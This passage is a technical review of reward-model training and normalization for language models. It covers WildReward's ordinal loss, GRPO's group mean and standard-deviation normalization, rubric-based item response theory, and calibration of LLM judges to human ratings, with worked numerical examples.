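Another way to get a common scale is to collect a judgment of each response on its own. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, took these judgments from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A user's next message can show what they thought of the previous answer, for example by thanking the model or pointing out an error. But in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

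An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the reactions into five levels, with neutral as the default when the evidence was weak. The team dropped the neutral cases and kept four levels:

1. The user rejects the response.
2. The user corrects an error in it.
3. The user builds on it with interest.
4. The user is clearly satisfied.

Before dropping the neutral cases, they relabeled about 12,310 of them as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar question within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples.

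The reward model, WildReward, learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each response: whether its level *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If *z* stands for the conversation history, question and response together, the loss for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid z) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid z)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinal regression loss, which means that it uses the order of the levels without assuming equal steps between them. The score is the expected level:

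$$R(z) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid z)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8, and the loss is 0.69 when the true level is 3. Adding 3 to the log-odds of each probability raises the score to 3.8 and the loss to 1.82. The shift doesn't cancel because the loss is computed on one response, not on the difference between two, so the loss penalizes a prompt whose scores are all too high or too low. The unit is more arbitrary, because the score counts every step between levels as one point, although the move from rejection to correction need not represent the same improvement as the move from interest to satisfaction.

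To test whether scores are comparable across conversations, Peng and colleagues took WildChat conversations that they had not used for training. They labelled the responses with a similar pipeline, reduced the labels to positive and negative, and balanced the two classes. Two of the authors checked the negative cases by hand and removed any in which the complaint reflected personal preference rather than a poor response, which left 948 conversations. WildReward had a higher ROC-AUC over the whole pool than the conventional reward models in the comparison, which had learned from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The team calls the difference significant.

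The models ranked quite differently on within-prompt tests. On RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional models, the best of which scored 95.1%. On the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, WildReward came first with 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional model. A model's rank on one kind of test is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another.

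### What explains WildReward's advantage?

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to training on a global scale. That is plausible, but the test set came from the same source as the training data, and the same language model labelled both. WildReward was trained to predict what this labeller would infer from the reactions of WildChat users, and the conventional models were not. The gain could therefore come from the data, the labels or the loss. A fair way to test the loss would be to train a Bradley-Terry model on the same 186,000 examples, by pairing responses with different levels from different conversations. If that model did as well, the gain would be due to the cross-prompt information rather than ordinal regression.

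A model can also raise its pooled ROC-AUC, but not its within-prompt accuracy, by learning which questions tend to leave users unhappy. If people who ask for code complain more often than people who ask for recipes, giving every code answer a lower score raises the AUC, even if the model can't tell good code from bad. The test has one response per conversation, so it does not separate this knowledge from judgment of the response. Including several responses of varying quality to each question would separate the two.

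The 572 corrected refusals make up about 0.3% of the dataset, but they show how easily feedback on single responses introduces a bias tied to one kind of prompt. Users had marked down justified refusals, and without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to do the same. Its accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. This bias affects the order of responses within a prompt as well as the scale across prompts.

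People also differ in how readily they complain or say thanks, so the same reaction can mean different things from two users. Using data from more users helps because individual habits partly average out. Among datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced reward models that were more accurate on RM-Bench. A habit that most users share, such as complaining about refusals, does not average out.

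WildReward also offers some evidence about the units of reward scores. Peng and colleagues converted the score gap between two responses to a prompt into a confidence level, fitting the conversion on half of the data. On the other half, confidence differed from accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. So a gap of a given size predicts accuracy fairly well over the benchmark as a whole. But the measure groups responses by confidence, not by prompt, so the confidence levels may still be too high on some prompts and too low on others.

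The contexts in these experiments differ mainly in the question and the conversation before it. The template in the model card for *WildReward*, a model released by the research group THU-KEG, has the same task description and scoring criteria for every response. Cross-prompt annotation also keeps the rubric fixed. Neither result shows whether a scorer keeps one scale when the rubric changes or when the demonstrations differ between responses.

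### Ratings and ordinal rewards

Rating regression is the simplest way to train a reward model on an absolute scale. Annotators rate each response, often from 1 to 5, and training minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. This ties both the offset and the unit of the model's scores to the annotators' scale.

That scale may depend on the prompt. Annotators might grade each answer against what its question allows, so that a 4 for a poem and a 4 for a proof mean only that each is good of its kind. HelpSteer2's human ratings hardly vary between prompts, which is consistent with this kind of grading but would also happen if the answers to every prompt were about equally good. Grading relative to the question may be undesirable when a threshold is used to withhold poor answers from users, since the best possible answer to a very hard question can still be wrong.

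*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings with preference pairs. For each response, the model gives a probability to every rating on a fixed scale, and the chance that the preferred response *c* beats the rejected response *d* is

$$P(c \succ d) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_d(t)$$

This adds up the probability of every combination of ratings in which *c* has the higher one. Preferences alone do not make a bounded scale absolute. Ratings of 3 and 2, each given with probability 1, fit the label perfectly, and so do ratings of 9 and 8. In practice, training pushes preferred responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom. Ratings for different prompts therefore cover similar ranges, but only by convention, regardless of how good the answers are.

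The method therefore has a second stage, which uses labels of good, normal or bad for individual responses. Each label corresponds to a region of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 9, for instance, good might cover 7 to 9, and the model would learn to put most of its probability there. With these labels, two excellent answers can both score high while the model still ranks one above the other. Only some of the training pairs need these labels.

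The second stage hardly changed the results on standard benchmarks. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest (72 billion parameters). Those benchmarks mostly test the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so they would not measure most of what the quality labels add.

Ordinal feedback can also mean grading the comparison itself, with options such as "slightly better" or a tie, as in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025). These grades give more information about the size of the gap between two responses, and could help to align units if people use them consistently. But they still describe a difference, so if both responses answer the same prompt, the grades don't determine that prompt's offset any more than a simple choice would.

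## The case for comparing only within a group of responses

If a scorer's offset and unit may change between prompts, a cautious developer can choose to compare only responses to the same prompt, which normally share a context. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, does this during training by comparing each response with a group of responses to the same prompt. This protects against differences between prompts, but not against different contexts within a group.

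### What the mean and the standard deviation remove

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict the reward that a response should earn. GRPO estimates this from the group instead. The language model writes G responses to a prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), a reward model scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

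$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. According to the paper, this suits reward models because they usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

To see what each operation does, take the earlier model of a score, *r = a + q/u*. If the whole group shares one offset *a* and one unit *u*, then

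$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{u}, \qquad \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\text{std}(q)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean from each score removes the offset, because both contain it. Dividing the results by their standard deviation removes the unit, because it scales both. Suppose three responses have qualities of -1, 0 and 1. Under a rubric with an offset of 6 and a unit of 1, they score 5, 6 and 7. Under a rubric with an offset of 4 and a unit of 0.5, they score 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting the means leaves -1, 0, 1 and -2, 0, 2. The sample standard deviations are 1 and 2, so after division both sets are -1, 0, 1.

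In theory, subtracting the mean is harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the standard proof that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so a push that is equal for every response cancels on average. The benefit is less noise. With raw scores of 101 and 99, training would push up both sampled responses almost equally, and only the average over many samples would reveal that one is better. (The group mean does include the response's own score, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, compared with a baseline taken from the other responses.)

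Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

### What the division loses

The second formula has the spread of true quality in its denominator, so the division removes real differences in spread along with the unit. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give the example of two groups of scores, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, which both become {-1, 0, 1}. If the scores share a scale, the first group contains a failure and an excellent answer while the second contains three near-ties, yet training treats the differences within each group as equally large.

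A group's scores can have a narrow spread because the responses are about equally good or because one point stands for a lot of quality in that context. Dividing by the spread is right only in the second case, and the scores of one group aren't enough to tell which case applies. GRPO always divides, as if every difference in spread came from the scale.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference, so gaps of 0.9 and 0.001 produce the same advantages. Larger groups have a similar problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers eight responses, of which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. The highest-scoring response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get -0.35 each, exactly as if one answer were right and seven were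 wrong. When the slight lead is noise in the scoring, training makes a full-size update in an arbitrary direction.

Such noise is common with LLM judges. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and rescored every group ten times. When the reward came only from a judge's rubric verdicts and overall grades, the same response's advantage changed sign between runs 18.6% of the time. Adding automatic checks of explicit requirements, such as a word limit, reduced this to 11.8%. The responses to each of these prompts differed in how many requirements they met, so the advantage might well change sign more often in groups of near-ties.

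To test the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, the same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. One run used the GRPO formula, and the other subtracted the group mean and multiplied the result by 6. With that multiplier, rewards of {0, 0.5, 1} give advantages of -3, 0 and 3, and rewards of {0.45, 0.5, 0.55} give -0.3, 0 and 0.3. The runs looked similar at first, but the run without division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. This is direct evidence about graded rewards, but it comes from one diagnostic comparison that used a weaker judge than the team's main experiments.

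Subtracting the mean also discards the absolute level of the scores. Three responses that all score 0.9 get advantages of zero, and so do three that all score 0.2. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes what happens when every response is correct and training adds artificial responses with a reward of zero. With eight correct responses and one artificial failure, each correct response gets an advantage of 0.33 and the failure gets -2.67. Adding more failures raises the advantage of the correct responses, but the paper finds that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

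Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer test showed that the level can contain real information. A developer can't use advantages alone to find out which prompts have good answers, or whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

### Group, batch or no normalization

Liu, Chen and colleagues object to the division for another reason, which they call difficulty bias. Rewards have a low standard deviation when nearly all responses to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight.

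The size of this effect follows from the formula. Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a share *p* of the group is correct. The standard deviation is then σ = √(p(1−p)). Let Δ be the difference between the average update direction for correct responses and the one for wrong responses. The group's total update is

$$\sigma^2 \Delta \ \text{ without division}, \qquad \sigma \Delta \ \text{ with division}$$

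*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this identity to reduce the differences between the three methods to how each treats σ. GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO (the alternative that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose) does not, and DAPO divides but discards groups in which σ is zero. σ is 0.24 for a hard question with 1 correct answer in 16, and 0.5 for a medium-difficulty question with 8. The hard question's multiplier is 23% of the medium question's without division and 48% with it. Division therefore roughly doubles the hard question's relative weight, although the medium question still has the larger multiplier.

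In the team's experiments, Dr. GRPO produced shorter wrong answers than GRPO at similar levels of reward. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

Another option is to calculate the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts. In a batch of the two groups above, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives advantages of ±1.57 for the wide group and ±0.16 for the narrow one, which preserves the tenfold difference in spread. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that, for the method it studies, dividing the whole batch by one number preserves the optimal policy and the convergence guarantee, whereas a factor that varies by prompt breaks the guarantee.

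Some methods also compute the mean over the whole batch. All responses to a leniently scored prompt may then have positive advantages. This effect cancels out on average, for the reason given above, but it adds noise to each update.

| Normalization | Removes each prompt's offset | Removes differences in unit | Keeps real differences in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean and group standard deviation (GRPO) | Yes | Yes | No |
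| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Batch mean and batch standard deviation | No | No | Yes |

No row has "yes" in all three columns. A method that uses only the group's scores can't both correct the unit and keep the spread.

Experiments differ on how much the choice matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems, with eight responses per problem. Removing the division by the standard deviation from a batch-level method made training more stable and effective on easy problems but hardly mattered on hard ones. According to the team, the model soon answers almost all easy problems alike, so the standard deviation becomes very small and dividing by it inflates the updates. In a separate test, combining the group mean with the batch standard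 deviation clearly beat using the group for both.

Other teams found almost no difference:

- *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, compared normalization by group, normalization by minibatch and no normalization. It found no significant effect on benchmark results or response length, and Mistral chose the minibatch version.
- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared division by the group's standard deviation, division by the batch's and no division, on an 8-billion-parameter model with math problems. All three performed similarly. The paper adopts the batch version as theoretically sound and marginally better.
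- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. Dropping the division, along with the length normalization, gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. The gap is about as large as the difference between runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

These null results come from math problems on which an answer is either right or wrong (*Magistral* adds small rewards, such as for format). Right-or-wrong rewards limit the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with up to 16 responses, any group with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 2.1. With eight responses, the limit is about 1.5.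 If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the division has no effect.

Scores from a judge or a reward model have no such floor. The factor is 10 in Weng and colleagues' example, and it grows as nearly tied scores get closer together.

The same paper tested simulated control tasks, where rewards are graded. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the mean score by no more than 0.003, except in one version of a pendulum task, where it led to a lower score. In the other pendulum version and a running task, the spread of rewards was similar for most starting positions, with the 95th percentile at most about three times the 5th. Dividing does the most harm when spreads vary widely, because starting positions with almost nothing to learn then get as much weight as those with the most to learn.

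The findings are therefore less contradictory than they look. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation usually makes little difference, except when training on easy problems. For graded scores, the evidence is thinner, but it favors subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The case for dividing would be strong only if units differed between prompts by more than real spreads do, and none of these experiments measured that.

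### When each response has its own context

All four rows of the table assume that the responses in a group share an offset. This fails when each response has its own rubric or demonstration. With a separate offset *a* for each response and equal units of 1, subtracting the mean gives

$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + (a_i - \bar a)$$

Only the average offset cancels. Whatever a response's own context adds beyond that average stays in its advantage.

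Take four responses in contexts that differ in how generously the scorer marks:

| Response | True quality | Offset | Score | Correct advantage | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | -0.3 | 0.3 | +0.15 | -0.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | -0.05 | -0.05 |
| D | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 | -0.15 | +0.15 |

Training makes the best response less likely and the worst more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it turns -0.15 and +0.15 into -1.16 and +1.16 without changing their signs.

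The problem cannot be detected from the scores alone. The four scores are the same numbers as the true qualities in a different order, so their mean and standard deviation are correct. A developer who monitors these statistics during training would see nothing wrong.

A larger group doesn't remove the offsets that different contexts add to the scores. It gives a more precise estimate of the average offset, but each score still includes its own. More training helps only if the offsets are random across responses, in which case they are noise that slows learning. If a certain kind of response is regularly scored under a lenient context, training rewards that kind of response for its context, and further training strengthens the error.

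### One context for the group, or a baseline for each context

The remedy that takes the least computation is to give every response in the group the same context. Weng and colleagues do this by writing the rubric and the automatic checks from the prompt alone, before the language model responds, and then using them for all 16 responses. They contrast this with OpenRS, an earlier system that writes a new rubric for each pair of responses. A shared context requires no extra scoring, but it rules out any benefit from tailoring the context to each response.

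If the contexts have to differ, each can have its own baseline. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, developed this for a related problem. They train language models that search the web before answering, and a response written after three searches tends to earn a different reward from one written after none. They sort the responses to a prompt into strata by number of searches, and subtract the stratum's mean instead of the group's. In their notation, the ordinary advantage of response *i* in stratum *k* splits into two parts:

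$$R_i - \bar R = (R_i - \bar R_k) + (\bar R_k - \bar R)$$

The second part is the same for every response in the stratum, like the offset of a scoring context. Removing it reduces the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance between the strata's means. Suppose half of a group has an offset of +0.3, the other half has an offset of -0.3, and the two halves are equally good on average. The offsets then add a variance of 0.09, about seven times the variance of true quality in the four-response example.

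The full method also divides by each stratum's standard deviation and mixes the result with the ordinary group advantage to keep training stable when strata are small. It beat GRPO by up to 11.3 points on average across question-answering benchmarks. This shows that baselines for parts of a group can work, but the strata were search strategies that the model chose, the rewards all came from one scoring rule, and the study did not vary the scorer's context.

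The distinction matters because a stratum's mean can reflect real quality. Zhu and colleagues prove that their method, before they mix in the ordinary advantage, follows a weighted sum of the improvements available within each stratum, with no term for moving from a poor stratum to a better one. If searching more gives better answers, this removes the incentive to search more, and the mixing restores part of it.

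Scoring contexts have the same weakness unless they are assigned at random. Suppose A and B from the table share one context, and C and D share another. Subtracting each context's mean leaves A and C at +0.05 and B and D at -0.05. This removes the offsets, but training now favors C over B, even though B is better. With random assignment, neither context gets better responses on average, so such errors don't favor one kind of response over time. Each context also needs at least two responses, because a lone response's score equals the mean and its advantage is always zero.

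Scoring one fixed reference response in every context avoids both problems. If the reference has a quality of 0.45, it scores 0.15 in A's context, 0.45 in B's and C's, and 0.75 in D's. Subtracting these from the original scores gives the correct advantages of +0.15, +0.05, -0.05 and -0.15. This takes eight scores instead of four, and more if the judge is noisy enough to need several references. It also assumes that the contexts share a unit and that an offset applies equally to the reference and the response.

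Alternatively, the judge can score every response in every context and average the results. This gives each response the same average offset without a reference, but a group of four needs 16 scores and a group of 16 needs 256.

When Weng and colleagues used their main judge and started scoring only after all responses were complete, a training step took 563 seconds, including 247 for scoring. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of scores, adding one reference per response would lengthen the step to about 810 seconds, and scoring all 16 responses in all 16 contexts would lengthen it to about 71 minutes. Overlapping the scoring with the writing of responses cut the original step to 449 seconds, and a faster judge cut it to 337, so the reference method may be practical. However, the judge used 16 GPUs of its own, as many as the training did.

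## The case for converting scores to a common scale

When one year's exam is harder than the last, exam boards estimate how much harder it was and adjust the marks, so that a grade requires the same ability in both years. The fourth view proposes doing the same for reward scores by estimating how each context affects them and removing that effect. This would allow comparisons between contexts, which group normalization avoids. But the conversion requires information from outside the scores, such as shared criteria, human ratings or an assumption about the responses.

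### Why equal quality earns unequal fractions

Suppose each prompt has its own checklist, and a response's score is the fraction of criteria it meets. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind many standardized tests, treats each criterion like a test question. In its two-parameter form, a response of quality θ meets criterion *j* with probability

$$P_j(\theta) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

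The difficulty *b* is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a* controls how steeply that chance rises with quality.

Two responses to different prompts can be equally good, both with θ = 0, and still score differently because one checklist is harder. If every criterion has *a* = 1, a response with θ = 0 meets 73% of the criteria on average when they all have a difficulty of -1, and 27% when they all have a difficulty of +1. A filter that keeps everything above 50% would keep the response with the easier checklist and discard the other.

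When all the criteria on a checklist share one difficulty and one discrimination, the fraction met, *p*, converts back to quality:

$$\theta = b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 73% becomes -1 + 1 = 0, and the 27% becomes 1 - 1 = 0. Difficulty acts as an offset and discrimination sets the unit, but only after the fractions are converted to log-odds. Adding a fixed number of percentage points to every score on the harder checklist would not work, because the gap between the two checklists varies with θ. When θ rises from 0 to 1, the easy checklist's score rises by 15 points (73% to 88%) and the hard one's by 23 (27% to 50%).

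### Predicting difficulty from the text of a criterion

Real checklists mix easy and hard criteria, and many apply to only one prompt, so nobody has tested their criteria beforehand. Yazdani and colleagues get around this with a network that reads the prompt and the text of a criterion and predicts its difficulty and discrimination. A judge, GPT-5.5, marks each criterion as met or not met. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, then looks for the quality *z* that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, by maximizing

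$$\sum_j \log P(\text{verdict}_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}$$

The last term is a prior that assumes qualities cluster around zero with variance σ_z². The resulting estimate replaces the checklist total as the reward in GRPO. The estimate assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, and this assumption fails if a judge's verdict on one criterion affects its verdict on another. In the team's checks, quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts.

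The method uses the formula above but replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar S shape. Under the sigmoid, the order of the responses to a prompt depends only on the summed discrimination of the criteria each one meets, so difficulty has no effect on the ranking. Under the normal curve, meeting a hard criterion counts for more. Suppose a checklist has two criteria with difficulties 0 and 2, both with a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that meets only the hard criterion gets a quality of about 0.6, and one that meets only the easy criterion gets about 0.4, although a simple count would tie them. With discrimination fixed at 1, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria on a set of medical prompts, and 39% on a set of science prompts.

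The gains in training were uneven. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, the method's responses met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than those of ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. On the medical and science prompts, the gains on hard and very hard criteria were 2.8 to 5.6 points. With two other language models, the average differences were -0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run. The quality of the difficulty estimates seems to matter, since Qwen3.5-4B did about as well as under ordinary GRPO when the team estimated difficulty from the pass rates of recent responses instead of from text.

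The predicted parameters also help identify which criteria are worth checking. A criterion is most informative about a response that has an even chance of meeting it. At the same discrimination, a criterion that the response has a 95% chance of meeting gives only about a third as much information. The method picks the criterion that is most informative for the current group of responses, has the judge check it, updates the quality estimates and repeats. With half the criteria checked, average scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full checklist, and judging took about 49% less time.

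Scores can be converted between contexts in a limited sense when both use items from the same checklist. Estimates from half a checklist and from the whole checklist measure the same quality because both use the same item difficulties. Adaptive exams rely on this to report scores on one scale even though students answer different questions. Two different checklists aren't linked this way, and the training results don't test conversion between them because GRPO's normalization removes each prompt's offset and unit.

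### What would link two checklists

Yazdani and colleagues describe the quality they measure as specific to the rubric, which follows from their formula. Adding 2 to θ and to every difficulty *b* leaves *a*(θ - *b*) unchanged, and so does doubling θ and every difficulty while halving every discrimination *a*. Verdicts on one checklist therefore don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, and preference pairs have much the same limitation. The prior sets the zero, and the prior and a penalty that pulls discriminations towards 1 together set the unit.

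If each checklist were fitted separately, the average response to every prompt would score near zero, however good or bad it was. Suppose responses to prompt A meet 73% of their criteria and responses to prompt B meet 27%. The verdicts would be equally consistent with B's criteria being two steps harder and with B's responses being two steps worse. Because of the prior, separate fits would attribute the difference to harder criteria.

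The shared network weakens this effect because it gives similarly worded criteria similar difficulties on any checklist, so average quality can differ between prompts. With eight responses per prompt, 82% of the variance in the converted scores was between prompts on the medical data and 76% on the science data, compared with 84% and 82% for ordinary checklist points. The remaining variance between prompts may come partly from the language model answering some prompts better than others and partly from error in the predicted difficulties, which had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with observed difficulty. These figures can't separate the two sources.

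Shared criteria could. Suppose three criteria appear on both checklists, and separate fits give them difficulties of -1, 0 and 1 on A's scale and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on B's. If the criteria are equally hard in both places, these pairs of numbers fix the conversion:

$$\theta_A = 2(\theta_B - 1)$$

The average response to B scores zero on B's own scale but -2 on A's. The responses to B were much worse than those to A, which fitting the scales separately had hidden. Exam boards use repeated questions as anchors in the same way. The weak point is the assumption that an anchor is equally difficult in both contexts. "Names the recommended treatment" may be easy to satisfy for a common cold and hard for a rare disease. Using it as an anchor would then shift every converted score by the wrong amount.

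Alternatively, a developer with two general-purpose rubrics can assign prompts to them at random. The responses under each rubric should then be equally good on average, so any difference in average score comes from the rubrics. The developer can also compare the rubrics by scoring the same responses under both, which requires fewer responses. Neither method is possible when a checklist applies only to its own prompt.

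Even with a single checklist, scores depend on the population of responses. Yazdani and colleagues keep updating their network during training, and they show two criteria, chosen as illustrations, whose predicted difficulty fell as more responses met them, even though the text of the criteria had not changed. Because the prior was fixed at zero, some of the improvement in the responses appeared as lower difficulty instead of higher scores. A score of zero late in training may therefore indicate a better response than a score of zero at the start.

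The case for conversion assumes that both checklists measure the same quality, which may not be true. The team split each checklist at random, ranked the same responses by each half, and found a Kendall correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28 between the two rankings. Without ties, that would mean agreement on about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings by ordinary points agreed less on all four datasets, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.27. Half a checklist gives a noisy score, especially when most criteria get the same verdict for every response in a group, so the qualities the halves measure may be closer than these figures suggest. Even so, if halves of one checklist agree this loosely about the same responses, it is optimistic to expect checklists for different prompts to measure a single quality.

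### Calibrating to human ratings

Human ratings can supply a common standard when checklists have nothing in common. Training on absolute labels builds that standard into a reward model, while calibration adds it to an existing scorer. The most detailed evidence on how well this works is Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, which fixed its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores. Its twelve judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the same corrections for these offsets would also apply to offsets caused by a rubric.

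Changing the version of a judge also changed its scores. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, average scores shifted by more than chance would explain. The smallest shift was 19 points, and the largest was a drop of 133 points, or 13% of the scale, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. If a school had made that switch between two years, its writing scores would have fallen steeply even if its students wrote just as well.

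In an additional analysis, not part of the registered plan, Sunkavalli used a sample of human-scored essays to correct each judge and measured the remaining error on 400 others. The figures are root-mean-square errors in points, averaged over the judges:

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the judge's average offset | 30 | 162 |
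| Subtract the judge's average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear conversion | 100 | 154 |
| Match the distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

The best correction removed 37 points of error. Subtracting an offset estimated from 30 to 100 essays recovered about four fifths of that, and even ten essays recovered nearly two thirds. Returns fall quickly for a simple reason. If individual essays scatter around the judge's average offset with a standard deviation of *s*, then an offset estimated from *n* essays leaves an error of

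$$s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$$

With *s* at 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160, which matches the table. Beyond about 30 essays, almost all of the error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which a better estimate of the offset doesn't reduce.

The correlation between judge and human scores limits how accurate any linear conversion can be. The smallest possible error is the standard deviation of the human scores times √(1 - *r*²), where *r* is that correlation. The study equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. A typical correlation of 0.52 then gives a minimum error of 154 points, which the linear conversion already reached. A larger sample of human scores would not reduce it. Scoring each essay several times would not help either; in the audit, this made a judge more consistent but brought it no closer to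 the human scores.

Equipercentile conversion, which gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ones, had the highest error in the table. Most of the increase in error would occur even with unlimited data, because a perfect match of means and spreads at this correlation would already give an error of about 176 points. Overfitting, which is Sunkavalli's explanation, can therefore account for only part of it. A least-squares line has a lower error because it pulls uncertain scores towards the mean, but this leaves too few very high and very low marks. Equipercentile conversion keeps the human spread. For the judge with the worst pass-fail errors, it gave 14% wrong fails and 14% wrong passes, so the overall pass rate was about right. The linear conversion gave 10% wrong fails and 16% wrong passes. The better choice depends on whether the developer cares more about individual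 errors or the overall pass rate.

Linking two versions of a judge to each other takes fewer essays than linking one to human scores. When both versions score the same essays, the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. With 20 essays, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, compared with 36 for an offset from human scores. In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

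An offset estimated under one rubric may not hold under another. When eleven of the judges gave each Brazilian essay one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by -0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. Each new rubric therefore needs its own sample of human-scored responses. A company with three fixed rubrics could collect 30 for each in a day. A training set with 10,000 checklists would need 300,000 ratings, which the developer could just as well use to train the reward model directly.

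### When rescaling makes things worse

A test on health advice had a much less encouraging result. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 LLM judges on questions and answers in Indian languages. For the rescaling test, they took two judges that they had fine-tuned on human ratings and preferences, based on Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). The judges scored 405 answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from 0 to 2 on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The team fitted a separate line for each criterion on a sample of human-rated answers, then correlated the converted scores with human ratings of the remaining answers, pooling all four criteria:

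| Human-rated answers used | Sarvam-M judge | Gemma 3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Rescaling with ten answers cut the correlation by more than half. With 80 answers it still lowered the correlation slightly, and with 160 it helped one judge a little and did not help the other. Putting three human-rated examples in the prompt of a fine-tuned Sarvam-M judge gave a correlation of 0.184, higher than any result from rescaling. The team tested fine-tuning with examples only on Sarvam-M. Adding examples to the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned raised the correlation from 0.106 to 0.184 for Sarvam-M and from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3, but only from 0.011 to 0.019 for Aya Expanse.

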